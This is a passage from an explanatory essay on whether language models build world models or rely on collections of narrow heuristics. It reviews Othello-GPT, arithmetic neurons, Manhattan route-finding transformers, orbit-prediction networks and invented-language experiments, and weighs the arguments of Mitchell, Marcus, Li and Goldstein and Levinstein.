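The figures in the first row are high, and they changed little with model size. When Nguyen went from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on TinyStories, using a slightly different measure of closeness, the agreement rose from 77.9 to 78.2 per cent. In ordinary text from these models, a pattern of a few tokens often accounts for the next word.

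However, the comparison gives the rules a large advantage, because it selects the best one only after seeing the transformer's prediction. With enough rules to choose from, some rule will agree with almost anything. Nguyen acknowledges that a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary would always contain a match for the transformer's top token. He therefore also compared the full probabilities, which did get closer as the rules became more complex, so the agreement isn't meaningless. But he presents it as a description, not an explanation. The transformer has to arrive at its prediction without being told which of the 378 rules to follow, and whatever selects the rule might be far less superficial than the rules themselves. The second row of the table is a fairer estimate of what can be predicted from n-grams alone.

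These rules are also very different from the arithmetic heuristics. For "226 − 68 =", a rule that keeps every token works only if the same subtraction occurs in the training text. If a wildcard replaces 68, the rule returns whatever usually follows other subtractions from 226. No combination of kept, dropped and wildcard tokens can express "the result lies between 150 and 180". If Llama3-8B relied on such n-gram rules, it could solve 96 per cent of subtractions only if nearly all of them were in its training text, and we wouldn't expect to find neurons for ranges and remainders.

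Nguyen himself thinks the best LLMs clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. The total share of matches can also hide the cases that matter most to this dispute, because a text may contain hundreds of easily predicted words and a single token that requires a calculation.

### Rules of invented languages

Researchers can also test models on tasks where familiar patterns of text lead away from the right answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, from September 2026, tested whether models could follow descriptions of invented languages without any examples of correct output. It used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, with Qwen run both with and without a "thinking" mode in which it writes out intermediate steps. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. The preprint covers seven tasks in three families, from a larger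 set that the team is still analysing.

In the first family, the models wrote short stories under three conditions. One prompt simply asked for an English story. Another also contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", but still asked for an ordinary story. A third presented such pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. After removing material such as repeated instructions, Zimmerman and colleagues calculated how many of the letter pairs in each story were on the list. These are the medians:

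| Model | No list | List shown, ordinary story | List used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

So the models weren't just repeating unusual strings from the prompt. Llama, the only model not later trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between seeing the list and being told to use it. This family is still the weakest evidence of the three, because the prompts differed in other ways and mentioning a strange new language may be enough to make strange strings likely.

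In the second family, the models had to put an extra, irrelevant verb next to each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". A stricter version also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Neighbouring verbs in English are usually related, so this instruction works against a strong pattern. All the models produced some pairs. Under the stricter version, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

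The translation tasks are the most demanding, because they combine some 15 to 17 rules and have an answer key. In the harder one, the answer consists almost entirely of digits, none of which appear in the prompt. The description of the language spells out every number as a word. "Her mother's cat" becomes 354075608:

- **354** is "her": a pronoun (3), female (5), possessive (4).
- **0** is a space.
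- **756** is "mother's": a parent (7), female (5), possessive (6).
- **0** is another space.
- **8** is "cat".

On the easier translation, all five settings came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. This isn't very informative, because a model could do the same by copying the names and word stems that the answer shares with the prompt. The harder task removes this shortcut. Its scores run from 0 to 1, depending on how many short sequences of characters the output shares with the correct answer. Qwen with thinking switched on had a median of 0.65 and translated some sentences exactly. GPT-4o reached only 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

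To check whether the right answers could have come from n-grams in the training text, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, which appeared in unrelated contexts. They also ran an n-gram model on the same corpora, and it predicted any token of the answer for only one of 12 versions of the translation prompts. The exact translations are therefore hard to explain with the kind of rule that Nguyen tested.

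Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some language models abstract based on meaning under some conditions. A few exact translations are enough to support that claim, but not to show that such abstraction is common. The results also don't rule out a narrower critique. The model that performed best by far had learned to write out steps before answering. Llama, the closest of the five to the pure text predictor that the 2021 paper described, performed worst.

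The experiments test the conclusion of the vindication argument. If a model runs on local heuristics and can still do something that surface statistics can't explain, then some local heuristics are not surface statistics. But nobody has looked inside these models to see how they followed the invented rules. They may have used heuristics, something more unified, or both, so the rules traced in Othello and arithmetic are more direct evidence.

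### Is every learned regularity a surface statistic?

A defender of the second premise can reply that all these rules are still statistical. The range neuron may respond to quantities, but the model learned about quantities from patterns in text. Nguyen suggests that his own account could be extended in this direction, with an LLM applying rules to categories of words instead of individual tokens and using statistics for each category. If any category is allowed, "pairs of numbers that differ by 150 to 180" can be one, and the range neuron becomes a statistical rule. Zimmerman and colleagues make the same concession about pattern matching.

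The reply is correct, but it saves the premise by letting "surface" cover every regularity that a network can learn from text. The word was supposed to distinguish a record of which tokens follow "The cat is on the" from a representation of where the cat is, and with so broad a meaning it no longer does. If a network learned from text to find weekdays by counting days and dividing by seven, that procedure would also be a surface statistic, as would a gravitational simulator derived from astronomy books.

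On this reading, the argument's conclusion is only that language models run on regularities they learned from text. Ilya Sutskever, who thinks they learn a compressed representation of the world, could agree. The conclusion also no longer depends on the first premise. If Nikankin and colleagues had found column addition instead of a bag of heuristics, that too would have been a regularity learned from text. The same conclusion would have followed, so the discovery of heuristics can't be evidence for it.

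A skeptic could draw the line in between, for instance by counting a rule as superficial if it depends only on the tokens in the prompt and their categories, taken one at a time. A rule that checks whether the first number is even would then be superficial, but a rule about the result would not, because the result depends on both numbers together and isn't in the prompt.

Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons in each model. For addition problems written as equations, 1,813 of the 2,304 labels in Llama-3-8B (79 per cent) concern the result, and the rest concern one or both of the numbers in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the three models, the share is 56 per cent. These counts are only a rough measure of what activates the neurons, because a neuron can have several labels and those about the result depend partly on which answers the neuron promotes. Still, they suggest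 that the second premise is false for a large part of the bag, even on this more reasonable definition.

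## Why do skeptics count heuristics as evidence against world models?

A skeptic can accept that the rules inside a network respond to quantities and board positions and still deny that they amount to a world model. This argument is stronger than the claim that heuristics vindicate the parrot critique, because it doesn't require the rules to be surface statistics. On this view, a world model must be compressed, abstract and easy to use for new questions, and a large collection of narrow rules has none of these properties. A network could therefore predict very well without a world model, but its performance should collapse when conditions differ from those in training.

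Older neural networks often failed in this way. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a program that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player hits a ball with a paddle. The program's performance plummeted when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels. A language model from 2019 relied largely on how many words two sentences shared to judge whether one implied the other, and it did much worse on sentences where this cue didn't help. Skeptics suspect that LLMs have the same weakness on a larger scale.

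### An orrery or a set of epicycles

Melanie Mitchell makes the argument most carefully in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). She thinks a world model should capture causes in an abstract or compressed form, be relevant to what the agent does, and be "algorithmically efficient", meaning that the agent can use it without much work.

She then applies these criteria to Othello-GPT. The 2022 study didn't impress her, because its nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves. The 2023 result with linear probes made her reconsider, and she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. She accepts that the representation is causal and relevant to the task, since edits to the internal board change the predicted moves. But she doesn't think anyone has shown that it is abstract or efficient, and the 2024 report of a bag of heuristics added to her doubts.

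If that report is right, Melanie Mitchell writes, Othello-GPT's representation resembles Ptolemy's epicycles more than a modern orrery. Ptolemy, a second-century astronomer, explained the paths of the planets with small circles whose centres move along larger ones. In Mitchell's analogy, a bag of heuristics likewise gives mostly accurate predictions but is hard to use for other questions. It is also tied to one version of the game and couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

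The analogy suggests a clumsy model rather than no model, since astronomers used Ptolemy's system to predict the planets' positions for more than a thousand years. It is also unclear who should find the model easy to use. Melanie Mitchell herself points out that a map needs a user who can read it, and that we don't know what plays this role inside a brain or a network. In Othello-GPT, the obvious candidates are the later layers. They can compute who owns a square with a simple weighted sum, so the board is easy for them to use even if researchers find the rules that produce it hard to follow.

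The 10×10 board is an illustration, not an experiment she ran. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens for moves and the larger board would need 96, so the network couldn't play on it without further training, whatever method it uses inside. A fair test would measure how much training it needs. A network with a general procedure for finding enclosed discs should adapt after relatively few games, but one with separate rules for each part of the board would have to learn many new rules.

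Melanie Mitchell thinks people probably use a mix of abstract models and heuristics too. She guesses that people can't learn nearly as many specific rules as an LLM can. Limited working memory, speed and energy, and a changing environment, force them to form more general models. She suggests that developers may have to constrain their machines in similar ways.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) rules out any world model behind the text, whereas Melanie Mitchell allows that LLMs have map-like representations, and perhaps something like an orrery when they keep track of who is doing what in a story. She knows of little evidence that they run detailed causal simulations. She concludes that there isn't yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs, though future experiments could change that. Unlike the parrot critique, her conclusion doesn't depend on any view about meaning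 or intent.

### Directions without a street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that a transformer can perform well despite having a bad world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained transformers on routes through Manhattan's street network, which has 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. The models produced valid routes between new pairs of intersections 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

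Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

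The researchers therefore designed two measures that test predictions further ahead. One of them, *sequence compression*, compares two routes that lead to the same state, which in the Manhattan test means the same current intersection and destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, then checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. If any turn did not meet that threshold, the pair scored 0.

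*Sequence distinction* compares two different states. Here a distinction is a sequence of turns that is possible from the first state but not from the second, and the researchers calculated

precision = correct distinctions the model makes / all distinctions the model makes

recall = correct distinctions the model makes / all correct distinctions

They applied the same measures to two Othello networks from the 2022 study:

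| Trained on | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low recall of the first two models is partly due to their training. A model trained only on shortest routes should give a legal but pointless loop a tiny probability, so it would miss many correct distinctions even if it represented every street correctly. The model trained on random routes provides a fairer test, because any legal turn could occur in its training data. It distinguished different states almost perfectly but still failed the compression test half the time.

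That failure could come from rare errors rather than from half of Manhattan being missing. Thirty continuations of 40 turns contain 1,200 turns in total, so a model that wrongly rejected one turn in 1,700 at random would fail for about half of the pairs. When the researchers looked only at the next turn, the model scored 100 per cent.

To examine the models' errors, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map for each model from 6,400 of its routes. A program followed the routes on the real network and, when a turn was impossible, added the imaginary street that let the route continue longest. The map for the random-route model had streets labelled north-west that faced east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. The errors weren't just random, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

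The researchers drew the map from the model's output rather than finding it inside the network. It also shows the model at its worst, because they chose origins and destinations differently from the training data, and about 20 per cent of the routes were invalid. However, maps based on familiar pairs looked similar. A linear probe inside the network correctly identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time, though the researchers didn't intervene on this information to test whether the model used it. Still, a network that encodes the driver's location and nearly always proposes a possible turn seems to have a flawed map rather than none.

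### What happens on a detour

Vafa and colleagues also tested how the models cope when a driver can't follow their directions. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a randomly chosen legal one. The model then had to continue from there. These are the shares of valid routes:

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
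| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the result as closing 1 per cent of the streets, which reduced accuracy from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. In the experiment, though, the 1 per cent is the chance of a detour at each turn. The first model's training routes averaged about 38 turns, and a route of that length includes at least one detour with a probability of

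1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%

The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so the model seems to have failed at almost every detour. That makes it look even more brittle than the usual description suggests.

MIT's article reports that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns. The impossible street map that the paper presents most prominently also comes from this model. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always lead to brittle behaviour, and the variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal.

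The Othello results are similar. When 10 per cent of moves were replaced at random, the network trained on championship games completed only 5 per cent of its games legally, while the one trained on random games completed 97 per cent. This counts against the argument from heuristics, because the 2024 group found its bag of heuristics in a network trained on random games, and such a network passes the skeptics' own test of coherence. The boards in the compression test probably come mostly from early in the game, since two random games rarely reach the same board later, but the sampled continuations ran to the end.

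Skeptics infer that models built on narrow rules will fail under new conditions. Two of the Manhattan models did fail, but Vafa and colleagues didn't trace the rules inside them. Researchers have traced rules in Othello-GPT, which didn't fail. The arithmetic studies give the inference some support, because Llama models with heuristic neurons solved fewer multiplications in some formats than in others.

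### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why the orbits are ellipses and also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

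They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the data. The researchers then gave it a little extra training, known as fine-tuning, on a new task. Instead of the next position, it had to predict the force between a planet and its sun:

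F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using gravity to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples. The researchers gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the positions of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test on many solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses and positions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it relied on piecemeal heuristics. The odd formulas mainly show that the network's predictions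 were bad. They don't show that the network contains five laws, because a search program returns some formula for any set of numbers.

The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass from its orbit doesn't seem to explain the network's failure. A planet much lighter than its sun does move in almost the same way whatever its mass, but in the test on our solar system, the researchers removed mass from the problem by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better.

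The way the network received the positions may have been a bigger obstacle. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so nothing in the input showed which bins were neighbours. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the same trained network and found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute accurate distances or forces.

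Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training so that errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use:

| Positions available | Force, read by a linear probe (R²) | Shape of the ellipse, read by a linear probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
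| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a × (Δt)²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a, and so in effect computes the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions.

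So a transformer trained only to predict orbits can learn to represent forces, and the 2025 result doesn't show otherwise. But the original network still failed, and Liu and colleagues had to choose their set-up carefully to get a different result. They also used only probes, and didn't edit activations or repeat the test of adaptation to a new task.

Adaptation tests can also miss a world model. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks on 100 examples in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfectly consistent), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with random starting weights scored 0.71. Yet probes and edits have shown that networks like this represent the board and use it.

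On more natural tasks, the earlier training did help. When the transformer learned to predict whether Black or White had more discs, its accuracy was 96 per cent with prior training on Othello and 75 per cent without. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves, since only legal moves matter for the training task. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. Scientists who hope to learn physics from a network have reason to worry about this, because a representation that is good enough for one task may lack information required for another.

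All these networks are small and learned from one kind of data, so the results may not apply to LLMs. Both teams also ran small tests on them. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people and three seats when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further statements the same way for both sets in only 21 per cent of cases. Each case involved five statements, so misjudging about one statement in six would give about this score. That is a real weakness on such a simple puzzle, but it is far from showing that GPT-4 has no model of the seats.

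In 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received orbits from five solar systems, with the force given at 10 of 450 positions in each. They were asked to fill in the missing numbers but not told that these were forces, and most of their answers were poor. LLMs can generally state Newton's law when asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

### Must a world model be unified?

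Even if bags of heuristics turn out to be brittle, the skeptical conclusion depends on a further premise, that a collection of separate rules can't be a world model. None of the definitions Melanie Mitchell collects requires a world model to be unified, but her criteria of compression and efficiency favor one that is. One general procedure takes up less space than many narrow rules and is easier to change. If diagonal captures no longer counted in Othello, a programmer could delete the diagonals from a list of directions, but in a network with separate rules for each part of the board, many of those rules would have to change.

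This is a good reason to prefer a unified model, but it doesn't justify making unity part of the definition of a world model. Someone may know the way from home to work and from home to the station without being able to say how to get from work to the station. We would normally say this person has an incomplete idea of the town. And if people do use a mix of abstract models and heuristics, as Melanie Mitchell thinks, then strictly requiring unity would imply that they have no world model in much of daily life.

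Unity is also different from coherence. Vafa's measures test for coherence, meaning that a network responds the same way to the same state and differently to different states. A bag of heuristics can pass, as the Othello network trained on random games apparently does. A network that fits ellipses has one compact method for every orbit in its data, but Liu and colleagues call it a curve-fitter because it lacks the law that produces the orbits. It couldn't predict how the earth's path would change if the sun became heavier.

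Asking which questions a network's representation can answer is therefore more useful than asking whether the network has one mechanism or many. Melanie Mitchell recommends something similar at the end of her essay, and adds that we should ask how hard it is to get the answers and how well the model adapts to new situations.

### Marcus and the Wall Street Journal

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a much stronger claim than Melanie Mitchell does. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of entities. Traditional chess programs have one, because they store which piece is on which square and update the record after every move. He claims that LLMs "never induce proper worlds of anything" and do everything by mimicry, a view close to the parrot critique.

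Marcus cites a series of failures as evidence. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made such a move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. When Marcus played noughts and crosses against Grok 3 with y and z in place of the usual symbols, he won in four moves and Grok didn't notice.

These examples show that the systems don't track a game reliably, but they don't rule out an internal representation of it. People who play chess without seeing the board also lose track of pieces and attempt illegal moves. Marcus mentions one solid result against his view, the board in Othello-GPT, which is hard to reconcile with "never". He may be right that LLMs lack explicit records like those of a database. But his own definition doesn't require a representation to be explicit, and the network updates its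 Othello board from move to move.

Christopher Mims, in *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, a Wall Street Journal column from April 2025, brought the bag of heuristics to a wider public. He quotes Vafa, who says the idea "unlocked something" for him, and reports Melanie Mitchell's view with appropriate caution, as something the research makes seem possible. Elsewhere in the column, the possibility becomes a fact about AI in general. Several of its claims go beyond the studies:

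- **Models can't compress their knowledge into a mental model.** The Othello network trained on random games treated different sequences of moves as equivalent when they led to the same board, which is a form of compression.
- **Models have to see every possible combination.** The Manhattan models found routes between pairs of intersections that weren't in their training data, and Othello-GPT coped with an opening it had never seen.
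- **Models use one set of rules to multiply numbers from 200 to 210 and another for other ranges.** Nikankin and colleagues did find neurons for ranges, but also neurons for remainders, which apply to numbers of any size.
- **The rules might explain why performance is levelling off.** None of these studies compared successive generations of commercial models.

Claims of a plateau have also held up poorly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. It also cites evidence that reasoning models can fail even when they have the necessary algorithm and enough computing power to run it.

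## Why do others say that heuristics can compute a world model?

Defenders of world models reply that the skeptics confuse what a network represents with how it computes that representation. Othello-GPT represents the board, and the evidence for this would still hold if the network used many narrow rules to compute who owns each square.

The editing experiments support this reply. An edit to the internal board bypasses the rules that normally produce the board, so the edit's effect on the predicted moves doesn't depend on how many rules there are.

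The 2024 group even relied on the board to find their heuristics. They worked out what the A4 neuron does from its effect on the probe's readings for B4, C4 and D4, and they described the later neurons by the arrangements of discs that activate them. Anyone who denies that the network represents a board needs another description of what these neurons do. The group saw no conflict between heuristics and a world model. They planned to rebuild the network by hand from its rules, and expected this to add to the evidence that the network computes a model of the board as a step towards finding the legal moves.

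A weather map can illustrate the distinction. Suppose a meteorological office draws its map from the reports of 500 stations, each with its own rules. Staff on a hilltop correct the air pressure for altitude, and staff at a harbour ignore one thermometer on sunny afternoons. No short procedure covers all 500 stations, but the finished map still represents the weather over the country. The forecaster uses the map to decide which ships to warn, so if a clerk mistakenly draws a west coast storm off the east coast, the warning goes to the wrong ships.

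The comparison makes Othello-GPT look better than it is in some respects. Weather stations have instruments that respond to the weather, whereas the network's rules have only a list of moves as input. A station reports on its own surroundings and is usually right about them, but the A4 neuron affects three squares at once and sometimes activates when it shouldn't. Meteorologists can also use physical equations that hold everywhere to check a strange reading or work out tomorrow's map, while the A4 rule doesn't even apply to A5. So the comparison shows that a map can be assembled from local pieces, but not that Othello-GPT's map is as useful as a meteorologist's.

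### The crow on the windowsill

Kenneth Li, the first author of the 2022 Othello study, presented it to a wider audience in an article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). He uses "surface statistics" to mean a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind a sequence, and "world model" to mean an understandable model of that process.

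The essay illustrates the choice with a thought experiment by Li's colleague Martin Wattenberg. Two friends often play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside can't see the board, but after many games it begins to call out moves too, and they are nearly always legal. One day the friends find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches their current game. The crow nudges a seed after each move and looks over the grid before it calls. When one of the friends secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

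Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics. He does not claim that it understands the game or is intelligent, and he points out that it may not know what a good move is or that people enjoy winning.

The seeds stand for the board that probes find in Othello-GPT, and the prank stands for the edits. The Gradient's essay also describes a more systematic set of edits. Li and his co-authors took a move that the network predicted, flipped the occupied squares of the internal board one at a time, and recorded how much the move's probability changed. The squares with the largest effect were the ones that make the move legal, which hold the enemy discs it would enclose and the player's own disc at the far end.

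How does the crow decide which seeds to nudge? It might apply one general rule about enclosed discs, or it might have hundreds of separate habits, such as turning over the seeds on B4 and C4 whenever it hears "A4". The story works equally well either way. Li's definition of surface statistics combines two properties, being a long list and failing to reflect the process, and these can come apart:

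| | Tracks who owns each disc | Doesn't track who owns each disc |
|---|---|---|
| **One short procedure** | A program that flips enclosed discs in every direction | "Name any empty square next to an occupied one" |
| **A long list of rules** | A crow with hundreds of habits for nudging seeds | A record of which moves usually follow which |

The 2024 group's account puts Othello-GPT in the bottom left cell, so the essay's two options don't cover every case. A reader who accepts them as the only ones will easily mistake the bag of heuristics for a return to surface statistics.

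The essay's term "world model" is also broader than its evidence. The probes and edits concern the state of the board. A model of the process that produces the moves would also include the rules of capture, and the experiments don't show how the network encodes those rules.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

A programmer would normally write an Othello program as a loop that stores the board and flips the enclosed discs after each of up to 60 moves. Online commenters on the 2024 group's report argued that Othello-GPT can't run such a loop.

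In a transformer, each layer can use information about earlier moves only as it stood in the layers below. Let L(n) be the number of layers the network needs to complete the board after move n. If it worked out every board from the completed board before it, each move would take at least one more layer:

L(n + 1) ≥ L(n) + 1, and therefore L(60) ≥ 60

Othello-GPT has eight layers, so the loop could cover at most eight moves. To find the board after move 40, the network has to start almost afresh from the list of moves and rely on partial results about earlier positions. A rule that is usually right, like the A4 neuron's, can be one of these partial results. A chatbot can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them as input, but Othello-GPT can only output moves.

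Working in parallel also makes an algorithm hard to recognise. In column addition, the carry passes from right to left, one column at a time. A circuit with only a few layers can find all the carries at once. For binary numbers a and b, with columns numbered from the right, column i receives a carry exactly when some column j < i meets two conditions:

aⱼ = bⱼ = 1, and aₖ + bₖ ≥ 1 for every column k between j and i

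For numbers with 64 binary digits, this comes to about 2,000 checks, each tied to particular columns. Someone who examined them one by one might well report a bag of heuristics, even though two lines of text describe them all. Unlike heuristics, which may be wrong, these checks are always right when they find a carry.

Computer scientists call a family of circuits "uniform" if one program can generate the right circuit for every size of input. We can ask something similar about Othello-GPT: does a short description generate its rules? For the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, it does. Take every square and every direction, and require at least one enemy disc, or as many more as will fit, followed by one of the player's own. Each of the four horizontal and vertical directions gives 168 patterns and each of the four diagonal ones gives 91, so the total is

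4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036

The neurons in the later layers respond to small groups of these patterns, so they may contain an ordinary rule of Othello, written out separately for each part of the board. The early layers are harder to explain this way. The A4 rule ignores who owns B4 and C4, and nobody has given a short description that would generate both this rule and the rules for other squares.

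Using a separate version of a rule for each place on the board may also be less wasteful than it seems. The network has to check every square in a single pass and can't apply the same neurons to one part of the board after another, so even a general rule would need a copy for each place where it might apply.

These considerations make local rules unsurprising, but they don't show that such rules are close to the best solution. The readers who raised these points were partly guessing. Othello-GPT also has 25 million parameters, which is a lot for such a small game, and the 2024 group worried that it had enough room to store many rules that a smaller network would have to merge.

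Researchers could test the argument by giving a transformer the board itself as an 8 × 8 pixel image, so that it would not have to compute the long chain of flips. A participant in the discussion expected such a network to learn an exact method. If it still used unreliable local rules, the lack of layers would be a poor explanation for them. A skeptic could also accept the argument and conclude that transformers are badly designed for building world models.

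### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

A 2024 forum post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, extends the idea from Othello to all neural networks. Its author admits to theorising without being qualified. The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

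The post makes two claims. The "all there is" claim is that a bag of heuristics usefully describes what networks compute, and that networks handle new inputs by combining heuristics in new ways. The author includes search and planning in this claim and thinks heuristics could carry them out. The "all you need" claim, which the author is less sure of, is that learning enough heuristics and ways to combine them could lead to artificial general intelligence.

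On this view, heuristics and world models are compatible. The author expects networks to build their world models out of heuristics, and suggests that researchers could group the relevant ones and call the group the world model. Researchers would still need to look at the details to explain a flaw in the model, just as we have to look at how someone drew a map to find out why a street is in the wrong place.

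The post's notion of a heuristic is broader than the one behind the findings on Othello and arithmetic, because it lets rules feed into other rules over many layers. The author recognizes that a large enough bag of such heuristics could then describe nearly any computation. Even a desktop computer would qualify, since it consists of simple logic gates. The claim that everything is a bag of heuristics can't support the parrot critique, because it would be equally true of a system with an excellent model of the world.

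The post is more useful as a warning about the evidence. Simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures, so they will be overrepresented in what researchers find. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 stands out when someone examines it alone, while a procedure spread over thousands of neurons doesn't. This bias is a reason to be cautious about the 2024 findings, but it isn't evidence that such procedures exist.

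### Prediction as a reason to represent the world

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think the evidence is inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether LLMs have stable dispositions to act. But they find a strong case that LLMs represent the world, and raise four objections to the parrot view.

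They object mainly that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. A model would predict the next word of a physics textbook better if it represented some physics.

Goldstein and Levinstein connect this to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a mental state's content depends on its function, which in turn depends on why natural selection favoured it. For example, toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. On these theories, the state represents such things because toads that had it caught more flies. Training is also a form of selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. If some activations reduce errors by tracking the board, then tracking the board is their function. Unlike evolution, training doesn't rely on random mutations, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this makes no difference to the theory.

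The argument shows that training can favour a world model, but whether it does depends on what other methods are available. For example, when Liu and colleagues gave a transformer 100 earlier positions of a planet, fitting an ellipse was enough to predict the next one.

They also object that the parrot view overgeneralises. People learn from patterns and statistics too, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing. This is a good reply to the claim that learning from patterns rules out understanding, but it doesn't show which systems have learned more than patterns.

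They also cite abilities that developers didn't train for directly, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. On its own this is weak evidence, because the training text contains many lists of examples that continue a pattern. Finally, they cite what researchers have found inside networks, including a representation of the board in Othello-GPT. This is their strongest evidence, because it can show that a model actually predicts by modelling the world, while the argument from prediction shows only that it could.

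In reply to the charge of memorisation, Goldstein and Levinstein write that LLMs "do not simply use shallow heuristics". One of their two main examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the kind we do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorised its training examples, later found a general method, and then lost the memorised answers. The other is the Othello network that handled an opening missing from its training data.

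The second example is awkward for Goldstein and Levinstein, because the 2024 group think Othello-GPT probably does use heuristics. But their case for representation doesn't depend on denying this. It requires only that the activations carry information about the board and affect the predicted moves, and a bag of heuristics can meet both conditions. They would do better to say that heuristics needn't be shallow. They also doubt that Othello can show whether LLMs have causal models of physical processes, because its rules resemble a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others.

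### Look-ahead in a chess network

Other evidence suggests that networks can learn more than rules about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They examined the network without the search. It is a transformer that receives the board directly and has a vector for each square.

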